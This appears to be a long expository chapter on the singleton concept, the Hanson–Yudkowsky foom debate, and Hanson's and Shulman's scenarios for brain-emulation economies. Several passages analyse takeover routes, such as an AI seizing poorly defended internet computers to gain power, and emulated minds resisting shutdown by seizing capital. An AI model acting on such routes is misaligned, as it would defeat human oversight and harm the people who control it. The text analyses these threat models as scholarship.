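Bostrom himself worried that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that the waste might exceed the gains from coordination. He also thought that trying to create one by force, while other powers could still fight back, might do great harm, although he noted that trying to prevent one could do harm too.

His most serious worry was that the singleton might be a bad one. When a single state goes bad, other states remain, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because "all the eggs are in one basket". The most plausible route to a singleton adds to this worry because it runs through a lone winner with a decisive lead, whose values would decide what everyone else got. People would have a better chance of making a good singleton if they formed it by agreement, but the League of Nations and the United Nations give little reason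 to expect them to manage that.

A badly run state also faces outside pressures that can correct it. Rivals with better institutions may overtake or invade it. Its people can leave, foreign inventions eventually arrive, and the example of a happier country next door can encourage reform or revolution. Many East Germans watched West German television for years, and when Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands of them left. People under a bad singleton would have no foreign broadcasts to watch and no other country to flee to. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies as a safeguard. But its rulers could shut those societies down, and a regime that had gone bad would have the most reason to do so.

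## The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate: can one AI outrun the world?

Bostrom's argument from a decisive lead depends on how far ahead AI could put whoever gets it first. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints those posts, along with their live debate from 2011 and some later writing.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in the book, Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

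Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Speed wasn't their main disagreement, since Hanson himself had a model in which emulated workers make the world economy double every month to a year. Growth that fast would still be global if output doubled in every country. In a local takeoff, one project shoots ahead while everyone else carries on at roughly the old pace.

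Yudkowsky and Hanson usually called the two possibilities "local" and "global", and they used "singleton" for what a local winner might become. At the live debate Yudkowsky also suggested "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized". A section of his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is titled "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions". These pairs don't quite match "unipolar" and "multipolar", which describe who holds power afterward. A global takeoff could still end in a singleton if the powers later agreed to form one, and a local winner could decline to rule.

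### Engelbart and the imaginary tool company

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that wants money from a venture capitalist. Engineers use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the improvements are mutual, as when better lathes make better machine parts, which make better lathes. UberTool has picked a set of tools that it expects to improve one another extremely quickly. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

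The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the computer long before most people did, and he had a skilled team working on a loop of self-improvement. He never claimed that the team would take over the world, and it did not come close to doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

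This is only one case, and Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools fell short because they made his engineers somewhat more productive without improving the brains that would design the next tools. Still, the case counts against the idea that an early start on a self-improving technology is enough by itself.

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He meant them to apply to lawnmower makers as well as AI makers.

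| Factor | Effect on the winner's margin |
|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Widens it |
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens it |
| A valuable resource is cheap to grab and defend | Widens it, because the first to arrive gains more |
| Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results | Widens it |
| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Widens it |
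| Laws keep competitors from sharing information, standards or parts | Widens it |
| Buyers care a great deal about small differences in quality | Widens it |
| Users want whatever product other users have | Can widen it, whatever the quality |
| Competitors buy from one another | Narrows it, because suppliers gain too |
| Information leaks | Narrows it, because others copy the best |
| Competitors share standards | Narrows it, because they can use what leaks |
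| Society limits how much a few can win | Narrows it |
| Each competitor can find its own niche | Lets them all survive |
| More competitors take part | Shrinks the lead over the second best but raises it over the average |
| Competitors own shares in each other or share values | Mixed: they mind a gap less but share more information |

In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted with the post, Yudkowsky accepted every factor then on the list. He added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. So they largely agreed about which facts mattered, but disagreed about what those facts would be for AI.

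Hanson thought history was fairly reassuring. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but later transitions spread their gains more widely because people could copy one another. He said farming spread roughly half through farmers taking over territory and half through locals copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky thought AI was better compared to the origin of life and the origin of human minds, where the winners left their rivals far behind.

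### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky called a task such as writing a chess program an object-level problem. A programmer solves it using her knowledge of chess and her metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to find things out. Beneath both is the cognitive level, the workings of her brain, which she can't inspect or rewrite. Yudkowsky called whatever builds a mind the metacognitive level, which in her case is natural selection.

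Suppose somebody gives an AI another object-level problem, which is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself, and with a better memory it may find the next improvement sooner. The object-level problem has then become a metacognitive one, and this is what Yudkowsky meant by recursive self-improvement. He didn't count the invention of science as an example, because scientists learned better ways to investigate the world while their neurons worked as before.

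Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of closing the loop. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, she has received $30 after three years, and her total follows *y = mt*. If she buys more bonds with the interest, the growth depends on what she already has, so *dy/dt = my*, and the total grows exponentially. The example supported his argument about trends, though he didn't believe that anyone could forecast a real AI by solving equations like these. A roughly constant process of natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and roughly constant brains then improved technology exponentially. He saw no reason to expect the same curve to continue once the technology started redesigning the brains.

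Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to flatline or to explode. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can be run on its own code, but it might gain 50 percent in speed and then never improve again. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, modified some of its own rules of thumb, made a few more changes and then stalled. A chain reaction in a pile of uranium can either die out or grow. In the first human-made one, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky thought that a gentle takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

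The "keyhole" Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to pass through to improve gradually may be wider than he thought. Suppose an AI improves at a rate equal to the square root of its present ability, so that *dy/dt = √y*. Each gain speeds up the next one, but by less and less. Starting from 1, the AI reaches 36 after ten units of time and 2,601 after a hundred. Its growth neither stalls nor explodes, and the same is true for any exponent between zero and one.

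Yudkowsky could answer that the unit of time might be a minute. He pointed out that a fast processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, so the range of speeds people would find comfortable is quite narrow. That is a good argument for a fast takeoff, but it doesn't show that the growth would stay in one place.

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a jump did not depend on the equations. An AI that was improving slowly might seize poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, all its later improvements would run on the larger supply. He also took the size of human brains, which are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, as evidence that better brain design doesn't run into diminishing returns before the human level.

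Hanson replied that in any real case of growth, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the overall growth is usually exponential. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out everything that holds them back can predict infinite growth. He estimated that a takeover in a week would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

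Yudkowsky called this a misreading. He imagined people spending some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it got nanotechnology, and still more afterward. His argument would hold just as well if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be hard but not unheard of.

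### Would rivals be able to copy it?

However fast one AI improves, its rivals can keep up if they can buy or copy its improvements. On 3 December, Yudkowsky argued that this would be difficult. Two AIs that see the same apple may each form their own concept of it in their own internal code. They could agree on a name for it, but neither could paste the other's thoughts about apples into its own memory. Changes to source code would be even harder to trade, because a change designed for one architecture may make no sense in another. He observed that AI developers in 2008 sometimes got raw data from elsewhere but didn't buy ready-made learning to plug into a new program. If that continued, an AI's improvements would stay with that AI, as would the further improvements they made possible.

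Yudkowsky also expected useful AIs to be general. He understood Hanson to be predicting a great variety of specialized AIs that would trade skills and together outperform people. Yudkowsky thought this was like imagining a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers, because whatever enabled a machine to do biology research should also enable it to learn many other jobs.

Hanson thought a mind was more like a city. Someone could build a desert city with better roads and subways than New York, but few New Yorkers would move there, because most of a city's value comes from the people already in it and the many specific things they do. He believed minds likewise depend much more on their content (facts, routines and strategies) than on their overall architecture, so a clever newcomer would still have to catch up with everything the rest of the world knew. He cited Lenat, who concluded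 from his work on Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and then started Cyc, a huge project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

The dispute therefore depends on how many big insights into the design of minds remain, and how powerful each one is. At the live debate, Yudkowsky guessed there were about ten left to find. Hanson accepted that such insights exist but thought powerful ones were rare.

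Both men used chimpanzees as evidence. Yudkowsky argued that because chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people yet do no science, a modest change in architecture must have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that people won by accumulating culture, which chimpanzees could neither copy nor contribute to. If you gave a few people better brains and left them isolated in a forest, he said, the rest of us would still outcompete them. Hanson's account better explains why people kept growing more powerful for tens of thousands of years with much the same brains. But if a change in the brain made culture possible, then one architectural change had gigantic consequences, and he gave no strong reason why another couldn't.

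Yudkowsky also argued that people might lose even if he was wrong about locality. AIs might trade every improvement among themselves, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that can't receive investment or adopt any of the new technologies. An outcome could therefore be multipolar, in the later vocabulary, without any of the powers being human.

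### Total tech wars and the three landscapes

Late in November, Yudkowsky imagined a country getting emulated researchers one day before any other. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, those researchers might speed themselves up a million times within hours, so a one-day lead would be enough. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, suggested that a state in the lead could fill its emulated population with loyal ideologues, disarm the world's dictatorships and perhaps create a global singleton.

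Hanson answered on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars". He argued that because every new technology benefits some people more than others, anybody can describe it as a contest between us and them, or even as a total war. In a total war, the enemy wants complete victory and one side gains only what the other loses. People who believe they are in one stop cooperating, tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and put everything into growing and fighting. Their neighbours then have to respond in kind, so a total war exists, in Hanson's words, "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

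A total tech war is a total war fought over an invention. Each side thinks it must get the technology first and share none of it. Hanson admitted that brain emulation would be the largest disruption he could foresee, and that a group with a sudden final breakthrough might become enormously rich. But he argued that most competition happens under peace and property rights, and that the winners rarely harm others much by spending their gains. He hoped emulation firms would seek profits and come to depend on one another. He also warned that governments had already wasted a lot of money on technological races they had talked themselves into.

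Yudkowsky thought the phrase was inflammatory. He preferred "winner take all", which doesn't imply combat, and he described three landscapes that a technology might have:

- **Smooth:** nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- **Steep:** if competitors keep secrets, one of them pulls ahead through compound interest and dominates the rest. If they share, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and can't dominate.
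- **Cliffs:** even if everyone shares up to a certain point, one competitor then makes a further discovery and can take over the world. Or it leaves the agreement, builds on what it has learned from the others, and takes over anyway.

On a steep landscape, a firm that improves 3 percent a month faster than its rivals will be about six times ahead after five years. If firms merely suspect one another of holding back, they may stop sharing and create the race they feared. Yudkowsky thought such self-fulfilling prophecies were possible only on a steep landscape. He guessed that nanotechnology's landscape was steep and contended that AI's had cliffs.

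He then imagined an unfriendly AI that has already gained a decisive first-mover advantage. He expected it to take over the universe, which would get it 1,000 units of whatever it values, rather than share its technology and trade, which would get it 10.

The comparison leaves out the chance of failure. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent. If it lost 1,000 units by failing, it would need slightly better than even odds. The threat of retaliation could therefore restrain an AI on a smooth or steep landscape, but would do little to deter one that had already climbed a cliff. The comparison explains why a cliff would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI has one. Hanson complained instead that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly". If the word means an AI that sees itself in a total war, he wrote, then obviously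 it will fight.

### Singletons Rule OK

The next day Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one in which, other things being equal, a local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He stressed that this was only an option, which the entity might not use or might use kindly. Others might also prevent the situation from arising, for instance through binding agreements enforced by examining source code or by continuous monitoring.

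This definition separates what a technology makes possible from what anyone intends to do with it. A project that wants peace could have the option, and two governments could fight a ruinous war over a technology that gives it to neither. Hanson wasn't satisfied, because he had wanted to place AI on a continuum with familiar technologies according to how unequal its results would be. Yudkowsky had defined the end point, so they still needed words for the features of a technology that might lead there.

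They also kept arguing about war. Hanson said that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world more or less declares total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he was planning to write a computer program, that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and that he hadn't stabbed anybody. Hanson answered that a person who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, but an aware ant might well call it total war.

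In the same comment, Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted what is probably Hanson's best argument on the subject, which is that projects that say they plan to take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if new AIs can't do it easily. Yudkowsky was right that believing in an easy takeover doesn't make one possible. But people who wrongly believe in one might still start a war, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether the belief is wrong.

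This is a reason to speak carefully, and Hanson said he wasn't suggesting a ban on the subject. If there are cliffs, people need to discuss them early, because the agreements Yudkowsky mentioned have to be in place before somebody reaches one.

They disagreed less about singletons than about takeoff. Yudkowsky called a future without one "obviously abhorrent". He argued that many independent powers would spend huge resources on defence and burn the cosmic commons, and that a sadist who owned a remote star system could torture captive minds where nobody could reach them. But he wanted stable global properties that would prevent such things, whether or not a singleton provided them. He also didn't think every singleton would be acceptable, since an AI that cared only about paperclips would use people for their atoms. If fast self-improvement turned out to be impossible, his fallback was a shared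 operating system for uploads, with a constitution and control by majority vote.

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, though he was wary of the war that creating one might require. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if Yudkowsky's assumptions were true. In December he imagined a dozen people around a ring that makes its owner all-powerful. He said that if they couldn't make a deal, and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever was about to grab it, he would grab it himself and then look for advice. He mainly objected that people who overestimate the chance of finding such a ring will neglect more likely futures.

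### How they judged it later

The motion at the live debate at Jane Street Capital in 2011 was only that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Somebody could accept that without believing in a foom, or that one AI would take over in a week. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported Yudkowsky and 40 supported Hanson. Afterward the count was 32 to 33, and the largest change was that twenty people no longer took either side. When Hanson wrote about the debate, he put "won" in quotation marks and noted that contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

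In 2013 Hanson restated his argument from history. Growth had sped up greatly and lastingly with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and over those three events the gains had become more equally shared. He called this a useful but weak guide, which seems right for a sample of three. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its favourite analogy and refuses to leave it. In his 2013 report he proposed studying the returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The process fizzles out if returns are low, resembles ordinary economic growth if they are moderate, and explodes if they are very high.

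Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed sides. In 2014, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, Hanson wrote a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom". Three years later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his position in the debate. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can pass the human level very quickly, at least in a game with clear rules. It is weaker evidence for locality, because DeepMind published its method and other groups soon built strong programs with similar methods.

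### The prediction and the AI industry

People have gone on expecting a single winner without the argument that once supported that view. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post, observes that until recently most discussion of AI assumed a singleton, either because of a foom or without giving a reason. One of its examples is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading AI takes over the world or joins with its Chinese rival to divide it. Without a foom, anyone who expects a single winner needs another reason to think rivals won't keep up.

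So far, rival developers have kept up well enough to compete. Several American and Chinese companies develop advanced models, and some release trained models that anyone can download and adapt. This undermines one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting growth to stay local. In 2008, he observed that developers didn't reuse what existing programs had learned when they built new ones, but many now start with a model that someone else has trained. Information also leaks in the ways Hanson's list suggests, as researchers publish methods or change employers.

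Hanson's predictions have a mixed record too. Today's models depend on enormous amounts of content, as he expected. But he also thought that if content mattered that much, serious projects would import the knowledge in Cyc. Developers instead trained their models on ordinary text. The leading models are also general systems that can write programs, translate and answer medical questions. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about toasters better than it fits a market of narrow specialists.

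Yudkowsky had written that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers with only partial insight used huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI did little to improve itself. He thought this was possible but unlikely. It is a fair description of how language models developed in the early 2020s.

Yudkowsky also held that programmers could not push such an AI past the level of a very smart human and have it keep improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. Companies are beginning to test this by using their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. A close race today doesn't refute him, because he expected the real breakaway only once an AI could do AI research as well as people do. If he was right about locality, the company whose models do the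 most research should start to pull steadily away from the others, whereas if Hanson was right, its rivals should keep catching up even after machines do most of the research.

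## Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Hanson also described in detail what the world might look like if no project got far ahead of the others. He populated it with brain emulations, or ems, because that was the AI scenario he understood best.

Hanson developed the picture in four main works over 22 years. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) explains the economics of copying workers. "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" (2001) puts machine workers into a standard model of economic growth. "Emulations Go Foom", a post from the 2008 debate, describes the race to build the first em and explains why he didn't expect the winner to rule the world. *The Age of Em* (2016) adds details of daily life, work and social customs.

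### The price of a copy

Hanson's scenario starts with a brain scan, which may destroy the original brain. In the 1994 essay, he thought that an em with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that one with even crude eyes and fingers might enjoy life and earn a living at something like mathematics or writing novels. Engineers could then copy the state of her brain into a second machine. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as they had different experiences.

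Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. The lawyer may still agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can start in debt to a lender who buys her hardware and collects part of her pay.

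Most ems might refuse such an offer, but only a few need to accept. Unless those few can conspire to limit their numbers, they will keep making copies of themselves until the wage falls to about the lowest that any of them will take. Many other lawyers will lose their jobs, even though more lawyers will be working than ever before.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 human lawyers each earn $50 an hour. An em lawyer does the same work at the same speed, and her hardware and power cost $5 an hour. Suppose also that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, because the extra lawyers have to take less valuable work.

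| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Left after an em's running costs | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $45 | $50,000 |
| 4,000 | $25 | $20 | $100,000 |
| 16,000 | $12.50 | $7.50 | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0 | $500,000 |

The first copy brings in $45 an hour more than she costs, so investors pay for more. Copying stops at 100,000 lawyers, when a new copy would earn just enough to cover her running costs. Humans can't live on $5 an hour, so they have left the profession by then. But clients get a hundred times as much legal work for ten times as much money.

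If every em insisted on an extra $3 an hour for music and holidays, copying would stop at a wage of $8, with about 39,000 lawyers. But a single capable lawyer willing to work for $5.50 could fill the profession with her copies. Hardware might also be scarce. If there were machines for only 25,000 em lawyers, the wage would be $10, and the machines' owners could take most of it in rent.

Hanson expected this selection to change what ems want. Ems who value life even when it is hard would make most of the copies. He didn't expect them to become as poor as possible, since the lineages that invested best could buy the most copies. An em would keep any comforts that made her more productive and give up the rest. Attitudes to death might change too. If a copy ran out of money and lost her hardware, her clan might see this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

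Ordinary people would lose most of their wages as well, but total wealth would rise. Someone who owned shares in firms that lend to ems could stop working and still get richer, so in 1994 Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to whoever would otherwise lose out.

### Monthly doublings and copy clans

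The economy grows so quickly because factories can produce workers. Today a firm can build more machines, but without more people to run them, each new machine eventually adds less output. With ems, the firm can add workers as fast as it adds hardware.

In his 2001 paper, Hanson used a growth model to separate two effects of machines on wages. While machines can do only some jobs, they make people more productive in the others, and wages can rise. Once machines can do nearly every job, they mostly replace people, and wages may fall along with the price of computers.

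Hanson's estimates of the growth rate vary widely. In the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues, he calculated that output might double every two years if computers came to dominate the economy and their total power kept growing at the same rate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cited Hanson's 2001 paper for the claim that economies might double every few weeks or less. *The Age of Em* gives a doubling time of about a month, which would multiply output by roughly 4,000 in a year.

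The shorter estimates fit Hanson's view of history, in which growth sped up about a hundredfold with farming. A similar jump today would cut the world economy's doubling time from about twenty years to about ten weeks. But an economy that doubled every month would also need to double its supply of power and raw materials every month, or use them twice as efficiently. A large speedup is easier to believe than any particular figure.

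Copying also concentrates the workforce among copies of relatively few people. Suppose one em, Ann, drafts contracts 10 percent faster than everyone else on the same hardware. She can charge about $4.55 for work that costs her rivals $5, so her copies may take over the profession. All the copies of one person form a copy clan. In 1994, Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen ems might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new brain was expensive or the earliest ems had a long head start. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are copies of roughly a thousand people or fewer.

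Members of a clan might fight constantly or be very loyal to one another. Hanson expected some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make, because training is expensive and unlimited copying would drive wages too low to cover the cost of training. So even in his version, some clans would act as one agent on at least this important matter.

### What keeps power divided

This world has no ruler at the top, but that depends on four premises:

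1. Emulation arrives before other human-level AI.
2. No single group keeps the last key technique to itself for long.
3. Property and law survive the change.
4. Copies of the same person don't act as a single agent.

So far, AI has developed in a different order from the one Hanson assumed. Companies already sell language models, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson wrote in 1994 that his AI research had given him the impression that designing intelligence would be extremely hard.

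Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on brain emulation, because any program that did a lawyer's job for $5 an hour would have much the same effect. His political arguments are harder to apply to other kinds of software, because they rely on ems having ordinary human personalities, friends and quarrels, which other software might lack.

Even if ems came first, they might soon build other kinds of AI. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman asked whether a million researchers, each running a thousand times faster than a human, could really fail to do so in a month. Hanson replied that his post was only about a world without other machine intelligence. He had said in 1994 that human-level AI would end the era of uploads, though he thought that era might feel very long to fast ems.

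### Could the first project keep its lead?

Hanson expected many competitors in the race to build the first em. While a 1 percent chance of success cost a trillion dollars, hardly anyone with that much money would believe in the project. Once that price fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. After one group succeeded, its rivals would attract much more money. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

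The first em would probably also cost too much to sell. Her makers would have to simplify the emulation repeatedly, checking each time that she stayed sane, and another group might get the cost below a human wage first. Whichever group did so might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson found it hard to see how anyone could take over the world "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel".

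Shulman answered on the same day that ems could do the research that makes ems cheaper. Let *s* be the stock of research done so far, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

*ds/dt = h · e(s)*

As *s* grows, *e* usually grows too, so the same hardware runs more researchers. If *e* is proportional to *s*, research doubles at regular intervals on any amount of hardware, but ten times the hardware makes the intervals ten times shorter. A government that gave its project most of the country's server farms could therefore get far ahead without a runaway explosion. Shulman thought that steady growth would require a very specific relation between *s* and *e*, and a different one for each amount of hardware, but that is true only for a fixed rate of growth.

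Hanson replied that Shulman had misunderstood the economics. He argued that an em researcher costs her owner whatever she could have earned elsewhere, so making ems doesn't give a firm cheap researchers, and that other rich firms can invest in research too. Shulman answered that a leader with the only affordable ems would get far more research for each dollar than anyone else. James Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest post, pointed out that a firm with a worse design could still borrow all the money it needed if lenders expected it to make a profit. Shulman replied that this held only if lenders could count on being repaid and the firm could approach them without the government seizing its technology.

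Hanson is right about a market where several firms sell ems, because anyone can then hire them at the going price. Until several firms sell ems, the leader can refuse to rent its own to rivals. A year is a long time if ems run a thousand times faster than people, so the premise depends on how soon the leader starts selling. Hanson thought the leader would find the revenue irresistible, even if selling risked leaks.

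Shulman doubted that a government would let the firm decide. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles, since ems could make nearly everyone unemployable and upset the military balance. Miller expected governments to spend trillions on the race. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to win it, even though both would prefer to go slowly. Hanson answered that ems displace competitors by being cheaper, as most new technologies do, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war. His answer explains why a firm would want to sell ems, but it gives a frightened government little reason to allow the sale.

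### The Alices and the Bobs

In Shulman's next post, which was about property, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on Google's servers and specialize in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the new work more cheaply. Google will soon evict the Alices, which means shutting them down. Most other ems expect the same to happen to them soon, so the Alices have many potential allies. Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept this without resisting, because they were numerous and able and might have the support of ems in the army.

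He concluded that human owners face a dilemma. If the ems aren't reliably obedient, they will probably seize the capital they need to stay alive. If they are obedient enough to accept the death of their whole lineage, somebody could use the same methods of control to build a singleton.

Hanson denied that ems would need unusually obedient personalities. He wrote that many poor societies had accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the elderly, and that most of them weren't totalitarian. Owners could also make revolts less likely. They might replace old versions gradually, spread copies that would become obsolete at the same time across distant machines, or train each clan in several skills so that it would survive if one language became obsolete. They could even let other copies of Alice own the hardware, so that she would be the one to shut it down. Where ems had more bargaining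 power, owners might have to promise them a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality.

In 1994 Hanson had compared a revolt by uploads to short people rising up to kill tall people. Short people have reasons not to do this, since they have tall friends and know that blond people might be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among humans and use the same financial institutions, and he warned against treating them as property. But the Alices are all about to lose their lives on the same day, a threat that short people don't face. The comparison works better for a world where uploads can retire securely than for one where they are routinely evicted.

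Shulman also asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use such methods to establish a singleton. Hanson didn't give a number, but answered that repossessing bodies and checking whether job candidates had been peaceful fell far short of creating a totalitarian world. That is true of those two methods, but Shulman had also suggested searching digital brains directly for signs of disloyalty and restoring ems from old copies.

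### Shulman's superorganisms

In the 2010 paper, Shulman developed this into a general argument about evolution. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thought competition would favour such groups even if nobody planned to create them.

An employer could save an em's state when she is rested and eager to work, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Employers could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An em who wanted to stay alive would resist, but a member of a superorganism would agree. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage could drive the more self-concerned ems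 out of the market.

Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned toward thinking, that a traveller survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He noted that the survey didn't ask about a copy who dies while other copies live on. But an em could also accept deletion for the same reason a soldier risks her life, because she cares about something more than she cares about herself.

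The same techniques could produce trustworthy police officers and soldiers. A government could test one em exhaustively, copy her billions of times, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties could change. It might assign one officer to each of the other residents. Shulman thought the government could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

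Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own population in return. People who care about their own survival would see that as a disaster. A superorganism might see the losses as routine, because it could replace its dead from stored copies once it had built new hardware.

Superorganisms with different aims could form a singleton by agreement. Two distrustful countries could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides, to look for forbidden weapons. The countries could keep the inspectors from passing on secrets by regularly restoring them to their saved states. Shulman thought that many superorganisms could extend such a system to the whole world, partly to escape the competition that threatened everything they valued.

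He also gave a broader version of the argument at an Oxford seminar in January of that year. In the abstract of *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to any intelligent software that could replace human workers and compared the resulting groups to social insects. This version doesn't depend on Hanson's assumption that ems come first.

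### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that shared values can help people coordinate, but he thought they were harder to achieve than Shulman supposed. Evolution makes the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and firms get more loyalty than nations. If sharing values were easy at every scale, we would expect to see more of it at large scales. He concluded that organizations of ems might at most grow somewhat larger than ours, and he saw no reason for them to take in the whole world.

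He also thought constantly restoring the same em would slow innovation. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The em who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. People also already seem well adapted to working in loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might make them less mentally agile.

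Hanson thought ems could get most of the benefits of a superorganism from property, contracts and trade. Before an em makes a copy, she can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Even a loyal clan would need property rights to protect it from theft or enslavement by other clans. Once those rights exist, applying them among copies too takes little extra effort.

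This is a strong reply to the claim that markets will inevitably produce superorganisms. Even copies of the same person have to care about something in common, such as the clan or a country, to form a superorganism. If Ann mainly wants to survive, a million copies of her will each want to survive at the others' expense.

Hanson's reply is weaker against someone who sets out to build a singleton. A state may accept slower innovation in its police if it can trust them completely, and it can leave its scientists free to specialize. His point about scale doesn't apply to the joint inspections either, because separate clans only have to trust the inspectors, and no clan has to expand until it covers the world. Hanson's concentrated workforce would help the clans reach agreement, since a thousand clans could negotiate more easily than billions of unrelated people.

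The inspections might fail in practice. Inspectors need to remember past cases to catch a clever cheat, but restoring them to an old state erases those memories unless somebody keeps records that both sides trust. A trick that fools one copy may also fool all the others. Still, one successful attempt would be enough for Shulman's argument, since Hanson's required every attempt to fail for as long as his economy lasted.

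### What Hanson called it

Hanson named this world after its workers. In 1994 he wrote of an "upload-dominated world" and an "upload era", and in November 2008 of a "bot economy". In the comments on the 2008 post, he suggested "ems" instead of "bots", and Yudkowsky agreed to use it, though he asked what was wrong with "uploads". Hanson later used the word in the title of his book. None of these names refers to the number of powers, though Hanson's remark about world governments and cartels shows that he had considered the question.

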